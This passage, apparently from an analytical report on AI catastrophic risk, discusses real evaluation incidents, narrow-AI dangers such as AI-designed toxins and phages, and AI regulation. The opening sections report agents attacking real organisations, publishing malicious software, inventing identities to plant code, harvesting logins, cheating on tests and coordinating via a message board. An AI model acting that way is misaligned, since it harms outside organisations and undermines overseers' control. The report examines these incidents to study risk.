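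The Hugging Face attack prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports six runs in which Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. The models were doing hacking exercises and had been told they had no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing company.

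| Model | What it did | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | In four runs, attacked a real company with the same name as an invented one and reached several hundred rows of its data | Recognised that the company was real but continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, then used login details it had taken from a security company | Considered that the internet might be real, then decided that it was simulated |
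| An unreleased research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

Mythos 5 wrote early on that publishing the software would be "NOT okay" if the internet were real. It then treated the computers' 2026 date as proof that somebody had staged the situation. It worked hard to publish the software, even trying to raise money for a phone number it needed to open an email account. Anthropic thinks this fell short of good behaviour, whatever the model believed.

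Anthropic found no evidence that any model was pursuing a goal of its own, and considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. This judgment is fair for Mythos 5 and the research model, which had instructions to attack and false information about where they were. It is less convincing for Opus 4.7. Anthropic says this model kept going because it assumed the real company was part of the exercise, but describes this reasoning in only two of the four runs.

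Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK government's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 access to the internet. The model took a series of unauthorised actions there, so a faulty connection cannot explain every case either.

Anthropic is cautiously optimistic because only the newest of its three models stopped. Tests of OpenAI's models are evidence against that optimism. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes tests in which AI simulated the whole environment, so the model could not affect any real system. The researchers turned off the model's hacking filters and asked it only to complete a cybersecurity test. It sometimes went outside the test to attack software that other people depend on, inventing false identities to get malicious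 code into open-source projects.

GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2 per cent of UK AISI simulations (Constantin, 2026). This was a higher rate than for the older GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, so newer models are not always more restrained.

### Breaking into a hardened network

Other tests measure what agents can do when told to attack. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The institute then built harder simulations. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models have solved the hardest of these, an attack on a simulated company network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both succeeded in every completed run without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded on the same network.

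Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. The median cost was $168, and at that price a thousand attempts would cost about $168,000.

The conditions favoured the models. The institute had disabled the safeguards that customers face in the public versions, no security team was defending the network, and a mistake in the setup gave the models a head start. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre nevertheless urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026).

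The lack of defenders matters especially to the argument about catastrophe, which holds that a system needs many abilities because people will resist it. Here nobody disconnected a machine or changed a password halfway through. The result shows that agents have become very good at one of the abilities a takeover would require, but not how they would do against people who were fighting back.

### Did the agents do as they were asked?

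LeCun told *Fortune* on 1 October 2026 that the agents had done as they were asked, and that the sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain the tests, were badly built. Michael I. Jordan similarly sees the Hugging Face attack as a failure of engineering. Others put more weight on what the agents did without being asked, such as searching for login details and working on each other's behalf. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, called the attack "a major warning shot" in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

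The two readings lead to different expectations.

| Situation | If agents do as asked and the sandbox is at fault | If agents form subgoals nobody requested | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions rule out a method | Agents avoid it | Agents use it if it helps | About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face, and many wrote that this was out of scope |
| Different models take the same test | They behave much alike | They differ with training and ability | GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks more often than two earlier models |
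| Helping others would cost an agent its own task | It declines | It may help | Several agents gave up their own chances |
| The task is possible and the sandbox is secure | Misbehaviour largely stops | Some continues | Unclear, because impossible tasks prompted much of the cheating |

LeCun's reading explains much of what happened. A properly closed network would have prevented all three of Anthropic's incidents, and the agents at OpenAI would have had much less reason to cheat if their tasks had been solvable. OpenAI also gave the agents their overall goal, which was to pass the test. Training may even explain their teamwork, since a researcher told METR that agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases.

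But the agents at Hugging Face did not do as they were asked. Their instructions allowed them to use only one weakness in one program. A student who breaks into a publisher's office to look for the marking scheme has not done what the teacher asked, even if the exam was unfair and the door was unlocked.

The other reading fits the Hugging Face attack better, and it does not require the agents to be hostile or self-aware. They had a dull goal, and they sought access, login details and allies because these seemed useful for reaching it, as the theory of instrumental convergence would predict. Still, they were already doing hacking tasks, so it is not surprising that they thought of hacking. An agent that books flights might never do anything similar. OpenAI's two monitoring cases are some evidence that the problem extends beyond agents given hacking tasks, because those agents began with routine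 instructions.

Even if LeCun is right, safety would depend on developers building sandboxes that work, and two leading companies failed to do so in the same year. The Decoder reports that METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies.

### What the agents have not done

None of these incidents shows an agent with a goal that lasted beyond its assigned work. The closest case was at OpenAI, where agents handed over their notes before their time ran out. The agent that started the message board sent its findings to a successor with a larger budget, and a later group of agents found the board and adopted some of its methods. The project continued after the agents that began it had stopped, but its purpose was still to pass the test.

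The agents gained a great deal of access to other people's computers, including administrator rights on one of OpenAI's internal systems, but they did so to cheat, not to seize power in the way people fear an AI takeover would involve. When Hugging Face cut them off, some of the agents still running reported it on the message board or waited. Anthropic says that none of its models copied itself elsewhere or deliberately tried to escape. The agents that sacrificed their own runs also do not fit well with the blackmail study, which had raised the fear that a model would harm people to avoid being replaced.

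The incidents exposed outsiders' private data and login details, and several organisations had to repair their systems. The damage was far below the trillion-dollar threshold in one step of Carlsmith's estimate of the risk from power-seeking AI.

This is only partly reassuring, because the agents' goal was a test score, which gave them little reason to do anything worse. The agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of whether they would have done more severe harm in other circumstances. Cotra says the attack might be the last such warning. The investigators could reconstruct the attack largely because the agents wrote down their reasoning in fairly readable English. One LessWrong commenter expects such reconstruction to become harder, because a person supervising thousands of agents would see only summaries written by other AI systems, and perhaps no single transcript would reveal that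 the agents were working together.

### The same models in a chat window

All of these agents were built on language models. GPT-5.6 Sol answers questions for the public and also took part in the attack on Hugging Face. A task, a program that carried out its commands, a large budget and the removal of its filters turned it into an attacker. It therefore makes little sense to treat text models and general agents as separate kinds of machine, one safe and the other dangerous, and a law that exempted text models would exempt the main component of every agent described here.

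The agents also influenced each other through text alone. A few words on a message board were enough to recruit an agent, give it a job or persuade it to abandon its own task. Agents that read a post could act on it at once, and hundreds were using the first way into Hugging Face within hours of it appearing on the board.

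## Can a narrow system cause a catastrophe?

A narrow system that lacks the breadth to cause a catastrophe alone could still contribute to one if something else supplied what it lacked. The fourth premise of the argument for fearing general agents is that narrow systems lack this breadth, which is true of a chess engine or a protein-structure predictor working alone. But narrow systems rarely work alone. People decide what to do with their results, and governments and companies can give them authority over weapons or markets.

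Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger's 2018 paper *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* covers several dozen scenarios, including some caused by narrow AI. It sorts them by how capable the AI is and concludes that different dangers dominate at each level. Some of the catastrophes happen before any AI has begun to improve itself. The list doesn't show how likely any scenario is, but it is a good reason not to treat takeover by a superintelligence as the only one. The cases below differ mainly in what compensates for the system's limited range of abilities.

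| Route | What narrow systems contribute | What supplies the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse of scientific models | Designs for molecules or viruses | People with a harmful aim, skills and a laboratory |
| Automation of critical decisions | A warning, a choice of target or a trade | An institution that lets the system's output take effect |
| Slow accumulation | Many small disruptions | Competition, dependence on AI and perhaps an outside shock |

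Carlsmith's account of dangerous AI requires advanced capability, planning and strategic awareness, but people can supply the last two. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant, had no understanding of Iran. Its makers did the planning and gathered the intelligence. Arguably, the makers and the worm together had all three properties, so the account still fits. But preventing a similar attack would mean controlling people, since the worm had no motives to correct. People can also direct only a limited number of systems at once, which limits this kind of misuse more than it would limit a general agent.

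### A drug-discovery model and 40,000 toxic molecules

In 2021, the organisers of a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons invited a small American drug company, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, to speak about how people might misuse its technology. The company's researchers had used AI for decades to find medicines and avoid poisons, but later wrote that the possibility of misuse "had never previously struck us". For the conference, they used their molecule-designing program to look for toxic substances.

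In less than six hours, the program generated 40,000 molecules that met the researchers' threshold. The molecules included the nerve agent VX and several other known chemical weapons. Many were new, and the company's software predicted that they would be more toxic than publicly known chemical weapons. Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and two colleagues described this in a 2022 paper, and *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery* reproduces part of it.

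The program was narrow. It could not order a chemical, persuade a supplier or work out what a weapon was for. The harmful aim came entirely from its users, who were trying to give a warning.

Nobody made any of the molecules, so the toxicity of the new ones is only predicted. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of cancer drug design, concludes that the experiment showed how easily people can redirect such a program, but not how poisonous its designs are. In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) called the prospect of AI inventing chemical weapons an "unreasonable spectre" and remarked that the world already has enough chemical weapons.

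That objection is good, because an attacker who cannot make and spread a known nerve agent gains little from the design of a new one. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained chemists, but its 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo underground killed only about a dozen people. Poisons also do not reproduce, so an attacker would need an enormous quantity to kill people on a catastrophic scale. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that a narrow design program can be used as readily for harm as for good, but weak evidence that it could cause a catastrophe.

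### Viruses designed by a genome model

Biology is more worrying because a virus can spread without further help from whoever released it. In September 2025, King, Driscoll and colleagues announced the first complete virus genomes designed by generative AI. *Science* published the work in August 2026 as *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*. The team generated thousands of genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect only bacteria. Of the nearly 300 they made and tested, 16 worked.

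Some of the new viruses competed well with natural ones. A mixture of them quickly overcame two strains of *E. coli* that had become resistant to a natural virus, while a comparable mixture of natural relatives failed. The result could eventually help doctors treat infections that antibiotics no longer cure. It also shows that a narrow model can produce a working biological design that differs from anything known in nature.

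The results have clear limits. The virus researcher Simon Jackson points out in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models* that only about 5 per cent of the tested designs worked, and that half of the working viruses had acquired mutations, which suggests that evolution helped to make them work. According to Scientific American's *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. Should they be?*, the viruses are more than 90 per cent similar to existing ones, and the model's developers had not trained it on viruses that infect plants or animals. The bacteriophage in the study has only 11 genes. *From prompts to genomes* adds that a sequence can look like a genome but not function as one, because a virus's parts have to work together and with its host. Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace*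 says that the study does not show that AI can design a pandemic virus.

Experts drew different conclusions from the study. Jordi García Ojalvo, a systems biologist quoted by the Science Media Centre, thinks the risk is lower than with ordinary language models, because few of the designs work and researchers must test each one in a laboratory. Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University were more alarmed. They wrote in a commentary that the ability to compose viral genomes with AI now exists, but "the governance to safely steer it does not" (reported in CIDRAP's *AI-created bacteriophage overcame resistant bacterial strains, but experts emphasize need for safeguards*). They oppose extending this work to viruses that infect people, animals or plants.

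García Ojalvo's point is a good reason not to fear a novice who downloads the model, but it is less reassuring about a state weapons programme, which could test hundreds of designs. Better models may also reduce the testing needed. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* describes how biological models already replace some laboratory trial and error with computer predictions. Nobody knows how fast this will happen. Allison Berke of the research organisation RAND told Scientific American that scientists do not have a good sense of whether a full ability to design viruses would follow early signs of it within months or take longer.

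### A language model that writes DNA

These genome models also blur the categories that the argument for fearing general agents depends on. A genome language model learns from millions of genomes much as GPT-2 learned from web pages, and it outputs a string of letters, which is something like text. But it can't discuss politics or write a computer program, so it is narrow in the ordinary sense.

Bengio and colleagues nevertheless count some of these models, along with AlphaFold 3, as general-purpose AI. All these descriptions are reasonable, but whether the model is dangerous depends instead on which organism a laboratory builds from the sequence and what precautions the laboratory takes. A rule that exempted systems for being narrow, or for producing only sequences of symbols, could miss the models that most concern biosecurity experts.

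Few of these tools are protected against misuse. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of 375 biological AI tools, of which only 3 per cent had any safeguards. Another study judged that 23 per cent of the highest-performing tools had high potential for misuse. Of those, 61.5 per cent were fully open source, so about 14 per cent of the highest-performing tools both had high potential for misuse and were available to anyone. Neither study measured actual attacks.

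### General agents as operators of narrow tools

Specialised biological tools are difficult to use. This gives those who see general AI as the source of catastrophic risk a strong reply, which is that general models may matter most because they make these tools easy to use. A novice may not know which program to choose, how to prepare the data or how to interpret the results, but a general agent could do all three in response to an ordinary request.

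The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, identifies two dangers of combining AI agents with biological tools in its briefing *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026). Agents could enable less skilled people to use existing tools, and could help experts produce worse threats than they otherwise could. The Forum cites an early RAND test in which language-model agents could already choose and operate several biological tools. It also warns that testing an agent and a tool separately may not reveal what they can do together.

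There are signs of demand for this kind of help. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) notes that Anthropic disclosed five cases in which people hid their countries while asking Claude for help enhancing pathogens or toxins. General models are also improving at biological design. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Axios, 2026) reports that Claude designed proteins that bind to 14 targets, a useful step in developing drugs, and that Anthropic does not offer this ability to general users of its most capable model.

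It is uncertain how much risk is added by combining chat interfaces with specialised tools. Bengio and colleagues found little research on how much chat interfaces widen access to these tools, and the trial with novices in a real laboratory showed that good advice does not remove practical obstacles. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, considers easier access the most immediate danger and AI-assisted design of pathogens the gravest long-term one.

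An invented example shows why it is hard to say which system would be "the source" of the risk. Suppose a project needs a good design and someone who can operate the necessary equipment. The chance of getting a good design is 5 per cent without a narrow design tool and 60 per cent with one. A novice has a 5 per cent chance of operating the equipment successfully alone and a 60 per cent chance with a general agent. An expert has a 90 per cent chance with or without the agent.

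| User | Neither system | General agent only | Narrow tool only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0.25% | 3% | 3% | 36% |
| Expert | 4.5% | 4.5% | 54% | 54% |

For the novice, each system alone adds less than three percentage points to the risk, while the two together add nearly 36. The risk can't be attributed to either one alone, because removing either would remove most of it. For the expert, all the added risk comes from the narrow tool and none from the agent. The reply about ease of use is therefore a good reason to worry about general agents, but it can't show that narrow tools are safe in the hands of people who already know how to use them.

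### Warning systems and weapons

A simple system can be dangerous if its output can start a war. On 9 November 1979, live screens in the United States' missile-warning system showed a training scenario as a large Soviet attack. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system misidentified sunlight reflected from clouds as the launch of five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided the alarm was false, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles.

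Neither system was AI in the modern sense, let alone generally intelligent. They didn't cause a disaster because they could only inform people, who had other evidence and some time to think. If a government had connected either system to its missiles, a simple fault could have killed millions of people, so the danger in this case comes almost entirely from affordances.

Suppose that f is the chance of a convincing false alarm in any year and m is the share of false alarms that lead to a launch. The chance of at least one accidental launch in 50 years is then

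1 − (1 − f × m)^50

The figures below are invented.

| Detector | Chance of a false alarm each year | Who decides | Chance of accidental launch in 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 10% | Officers who catch 99% of false alarms | 4.9% |
| Old | 10% | Nobody: launch is automatic | 99.5% |
| New | 1% | Nobody: launch is automatic | 39.5% |
| New | 1% | Officers who catch 90% of false alarms | 4.9% |

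The new detector is ten times as reliable, but using it without officers is still far more dangerous than using the old one with them. The last row shows that the new detector would be no safer than the old one if its good record made officers trust it so much that they caught only 90 per cent of its false alarms.

Governments have generally been cautious about letting machines decide whether to use nuclear weapons. David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009) recounts that Soviet planners considered a fully automatic system for nuclear retaliation, but built one that left the final decision to officers in a bunker. In November 2024, the American and Chinese presidents agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Such an agreement does not stop AI from shaping what those people see or how much time they think they have.

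Autonomous weapons are also narrow systems with dangerous affordances. A drone may be able to recognise and attack a vehicle but do nothing else. One such drone could not cause a catastrophe, but Stuart Russell has argued that a small group could kill on a massive scale by launching huge numbers of them without a soldier to control each one. The group would still have to buy or build the drones and get them past defences, which would be hard to do secretly. A mistaken drone attack that starts a war between nuclear powers may be a more likely cause of mass death. Nuclear weapons would then do most of the harm, although the war might not have started without the drone's mistake.

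A narrow system can also act too fast for the people nominally in charge to make the decisions. *How might things go wrong even without an agentic AI?* gives the example of the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged within minutes as trading programs reacted to the market and to each other. An automatic five-second pause in trading of an important futures contract helped stop the fall, and prices recovered most of their losses that afternoon. People could not have intervened fast enough during the crash, but they had built the pause in advance. Such a pause is harder to build into weapons, because each side may fear that it will give the enemy time to strike.

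### Decisive and accumulative risk

In the cases discussed so far, a narrow system contributes to a single disaster. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that an existential catastrophe could instead build up from many smaller harms. Under this "accumulative" hypothesis, successive disruptions gradually weaken society until a further event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. The paper contrasts this with the "decisive" hypothesis, in which the danger is an abrupt, large-scale event, usually caused by a superintelligence.

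A superintelligence with the goal of making paperclips would be a single source of disruption. It could spread its influence through almost every connected system and use each gain in resources to make further gains. In the accumulative case, many different AI systems cause local problems, none of which would threaten civilisation on its own, but the problems make each other worse. For example, false news might reduce trust in government, which would make it harder to organise a response to an economic crisis.

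Kasirzadeh illustrates this with an imagined world in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake videos have ruined public debate, and insecure household devices have given criminals new ways to attack. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out among people who no longer trust any source of information, and governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

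One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is much more closely connected, and cites COVID-19, which grew from a regional health crisis into a global one. But the pandemic also supports the objection, because the world did not collapse, and the same connections allowed scientists to share data and companies to distribute vaccines. Harms accumulate only if they arrive faster than societies can repair them, and the imagined story includes no estimate of either rate.

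The story is also an imperfect example of danger from narrow AI, because its world is full of AI agents and personal assistants that handle many subjects. Kasirzadeh mentions that the argument would also apply to systems with extreme abilities in only one field. The story is more convincing as an argument that a catastrophe need not begin with one dominant machine than that narrow machines would be enough to cause one.

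Benjamin Bucknall and Shiri Dori-Hacohen made the more modest argument in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) that existing AI could be a risk factor, something that makes a catastrophe more likely without directly causing it. They proposed that it could do this by changing who holds power and how information spreads. For instance, a program that only recommends videos could leave a population more divided and less willing to follow health advice in a pandemic.

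A recommendation system could contribute to a catastrophe without any advance towards AGI, which makes the risk hard to dismiss. The risk is also hard to measure, because researchers would have to establish that the recommendations increased division, that the division weakened the response, and that a better response would have prevented the catastrophe. Each step is plausible, but the overall effect may be very small.

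### Losing influence without a takeover

Jan Kulveit and five colleagues describe another slow route in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because they need people to take part. Employers need workers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI filled most of these roles, institutions could neglect human interests with much less harm to themselves.

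Suppose a government that used to raise most of its money by taxing wages now raises it by taxing a few AI companies. It has less reason to keep ordinary workers productive and content, much as some oil-rich states can ignore their citizens. The companies then use their wealth to win laws that favour further automation, which makes people even less important to the economy. Each decision may look sensible to whoever makes it, since a firm or country that refused to automate could fall behind its rivals. Kulveit and colleagues think that people could eventually lose their influence permanently, even if no AI system ever tried to seize power.

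*What failure looks like*, an earlier essay, also rejects the picture of a malicious AI taking its makers by surprise. One of its two scenarios is a slow catastrophe in which AI makes people better at getting what they can measure. For example, a school system might keep raising test scores while pupils learned less of what their parents and teachers cared about. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* goes further and tells stories in which AI technology leads to human extinction without any single person or machine being responsible.

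But people can have influence without being economically useful. Retired people in democracies do little paid work but have considerable political power because they vote and own property. If everyone kept the rights to do both, people might remain in charge of an economy that no longer needed their labour. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that such rights last only while institutions have reasons to respect them, and that AI could weaken those reasons. There is no good historical test of this, because no society has ever been able to do without human workers.

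Gradual disempowerment is a form of passive loss of control, so it counts against the premise about goals. It is a weaker objection to the premise about breadth, because AI could replace most workers, officials and artists only if it could do most of what they do. Thousands of specialised programs might achieve this together, but the group as a whole would then be broad.

### Do the replies save the claim?

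The most common defence of the claim is that a narrow system always needs a person or an institution to give it a purpose and act on its results. This argument is strong for active loss of control, since a genome model will not hide from its developers and a missile-warning computer will not resist being disconnected. Possible exceptions are narrow programs that collude with each other and a narrow program that builds a general successor.

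The defence is much weaker for passive loss of control, because there the institution is part of the problem. A company or army that depends on a collection of narrow programs may be unable to switch them off without ruining itself or losing a war, even though none of the programs would resist. People would still have the technical means to regain control, so defenders of the claim could fairly say that this is less hopeless than facing a hostile superintelligence. But if nobody could use those means without disaster, the loss of control might be just as permanent.

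A narrow system can add to catastrophic risk as a whole even if it needs human help to cause harm. Nuclear weapons also need people to build and launch them, yet they pose a catastrophic risk. If a specialised model supplied the design that made a deadly pandemic possible, the model would be one of the pandemic's causes, whoever released the virus.

The other common defence is that people can respond. Human response helps most where harm develops slowly or passes through a bottleneck. In 2025, for example, Microsoft discovered that AI-designed sequences for toxic proteins could get past the checks that many DNA suppliers run on their orders, and software patches then reduced the weakness, according to Scientific American. Human response helps least with an automatic missile launch, which may be over before anyone understands it, or a virus that is already spreading. It can make a catastrophe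 from narrow AI less likely, but it doesn't show that narrow systems can't cause one.

Of the routes considered here, misuse of biological models is the strongest reason to reject the claim that AGI is the source of catastrophic risk as a whole. These models have already designed working genomes, the tools are widely available, and a pathogen could spread on its own, although nobody has shown that the models can design one that would cause a pandemic. Automated nuclear launch could be even more destructive, but governments can avoid it by not building it. The slow routes are the hardest to assess because the evidence for them is mainly scenarios, and they may depend on AI that is effectively general.

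## How concern moved between narrow systems, text models and AGI

In the 2000s, people who warned of an AI catastrophe were worried about AI that did not yet exist. The programs of the time filtered spam, recommended books and played chess, and none could do a job its programmers had not planned for. Gubrud's 1997 article had used the term "artificial general intelligence" but had gone almost unnoticed. Around 2002 Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, independently suggested the same term to the researcher Ben Goertzel for a book, which Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin published in 2007. They meant the name as a contrast with narrow AI, which dominated the field at a time when few researchers were still trying to build a thinking machine.

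Writers on risk used the contrast between narrow AI and AGI to explain where the danger lay. In their 2011 draft chapter *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky described a bank whose program rejects black mortgage applicants even though it isn't told their race. They took this problem seriously, but thought the AI of the day raised few ethical issues not already present in the design of cars or power plants. They argued that AGI would be different because it would work in situations its engineers had never imagined, so the engineers could not check its behaviour case by case.

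This was a reasonable view of programs like Deep Blue, which could not play draughts. It also made the danger hard to study, since there was no system to examine. In 2012, for example, Karnofsky and Yudkowsky argued about tool AI without being able to test the kind of machine they were discussing.

### From generality to effects

Deep learning changed this by giving researchers systems that learned their own behaviour, which was sometimes faulty. In June 2016, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which discusses a cleaning robot rather than a superintelligence. The robot might knock over a vase because going round it takes longer, or shut off its own vision so that it sees no mess. Amodei and colleagues argued that researchers could study such accidents without invoking extreme scenarios. Laboratories could now work on these problems with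 the AI they had, though Amodei and colleagues expected the problems to matter more as systems became more autonomous.

A month earlier, Karnofsky had proposed another way to avoid arguing about AGI. Writing for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, he defined "transformative AI" as AI that brings about a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a greater one. He gave three ways in which AI could qualify:

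- It does everything human scientists do in developing a technology that then drives such a change.
- It can do, without help and at a similar cost, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs or most of the world's wages in 2016.
- Surveillance, autonomous weapons or some other technology based on AI becomes the main driver of such a change.

Karnofsky wanted the term "transformative AI" to include systems that lacked many human abilities. He put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10 per cent or more. The third route could involve only narrow AI, such as cameras that recognise faces and software that tracks people's movements.

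Defining the concern by its effects helps people decide where to spend money, because they don't have to settle whether the system that changes the world is "really" intelligent. But the definition is of little use to regulators, who can't license a machine according to whether it will cause a revolution. Even afterwards, people may disagree for years about whether one has happened. The definition also covers any large change, good or bad, so a cure for every disease might count.

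Text models were still a minor part of the discussion. In 2019 OpenAI considered GPT-2 dangerous enough to release in stages, but the fear was of fake news and spam. GPT-3, released in 2020, could translate, do simple sums and answer questions after seeing a few examples in its prompt, without separate training for each task. After that, it was harder to regard text models and general AI as different subjects.

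### The letters of 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Later that month, Microsoft's paper *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* argued that GPT-4 could reasonably be viewed as an early and incomplete version of AGI. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangers from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk.

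Concern had moved from a machine that might exist one day to the next version of a product that people were already using. The letter's reason for concern was that developers could not understand, predict or reliably control their own systems. It listed propaganda and lost jobs as well as "nonhuman minds" that might replace people, so its worries covered both text models and AGI.

The letter never defined "more powerful" and gave no test that a company could apply before training a model. The leading laboratories did not pause. Musk announced a new AI company, xAI, less than four months after the letter.

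Geoffrey Hinton left Google that May and said he no longer expected AI to take 30 to 50 years or more to become smarter than people. One reason for the change was that copies of a digital model can share what each has learned. Later that month, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 researchers and executives signed it, including Amodei, by then the head of Anthropic, and OpenAI's Sam Altman (Veiga, 2026, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*).

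That sentence refers to "AI" without mentioning generality, agency or text, so people who feared a rogue AGI and people who feared terrorists using a chatbot could both sign it. This helped it attract famous signatories, but lawmakers who wanted to act on it still had to decide which systems to regulate.

### How the law drew the line

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, sorted systems mainly by use. A program that ranked job applicants would be high-risk, whereas a spam filter would face few rules. This approach worked badly for a model that could do both, and lawmakers added separate rules for "general-purpose AI models" during the negotiations.

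The EU's final AI Act, which became law in 2024, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Some of these models pose "systemic risk", meaning their most advanced capabilities could have large effects on public health, safety or society. Their developers must test them, reduce the risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. The Act's introductory recitals mention chemical and biological weapons, hacking, models that copy themselves and loss of control, so the law deals with both misuse and rogue AI.

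A model is presumed to fall into the stricter class if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A common estimate of that number is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable connection strengths in the network. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25, nearly four times the limit. A developer can argue that its model is not dangerous despite its size. The Commission can also add a smaller model to the class, and the factors it may consider include the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. Agency can therefore be a reason to include a model, but the law does not require a model to have agency to be included.

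In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on which models count as general-purpose. As a rule of thumb, a model counts if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission reasons that models which generate language can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, so they can usually do more kinds of task. It gives models for playing chess and modelling the weather as examples that fall outside the definition, however much computing went into them.

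People who fear only general agents tend to see text as a sign of a limited system, while the Commission sees it as a sign of a general one. The Commission has the better argument about breadth, because almost any subject can be put into words. But the ability to write does not show that a model can act. Nor is a model safe just because it cannot write. Evo 2, a genome model from the Arc Institute in California, has 40 billion parameters and trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. The formula puts its training compute at 2.2 × 10^24 operations, more than 20 times the guidelines' figure. Yet it would probably not count as general under the rule of thumb, because it produces DNA sequences rather than language.

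Other governments took more account of narrow systems. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, but set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Evo 2 would have been well above the lower threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. At a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration about risks at the "frontier" of AI. Its definition of the frontier included general-purpose models and narrow AI that could cause harm and was at least as capable as the most advanced models of the day.

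California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a safety bill in September 2024 partly because it applied only to the largest and most expensive models. He warned that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so. That objection is fair, although a bill that misses some dangerous systems may still be better than no bill.

Counting operations is practical because a company can estimate the number before training, whereas nobody can measure a model's abilities until it exists. But the count doesn't show what the model learned from or what it can do, and the significance of a given count changes over time. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, so in 2023 Europe's threshold was close to the one in the pause letter. By June 2025 Epoch had counted more than 30 models above 10^25. Better training methods also let developers get the same ability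 from fewer operations.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has a scope close to that of the European rules, covering general-purpose AI and mainly the risks that arise at the frontier of its capabilities. This scope excludes missile-warning computers and drones that only recognise vehicles, but the report does not find such systems harmless. Veiga cites the report's conclusion that current systems show early signs of some capabilities relevant to loss of control, but not at levels that would make it possible.

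AI companies tied their safety commitments to dangerous abilities. Anthropic said in 2023 that it would pause training or delay new models if their abilities outpaced its safeguards, and OpenAI and Meta later made similar commitments. A threshold for help with biological weapons applies whether or not anyone thinks the model is an AGI. But the companies decide for themselves when a model has reached a threshold.

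### Forbidding only the general agent

Some campaigners wanted to limit AI without restricting useful systems. In March 2025 Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, published the essay *Keep the Future Human*. He reads "AGI" as "autonomous general intelligence" and sees the danger in systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent, all three at once.

Aguirre would make the rules stricter as a system gained more of these properties. A system strong in one would face light rules in most cases. A system strong in all three would need government approval, and its makers would be fully liable for any harm. He would also forbid training runs above 10^27 operations and limit the speed at which the largest systems run. People could keep building what he calls tool AI, which is roughly what Karnofsky recommended in 2012.

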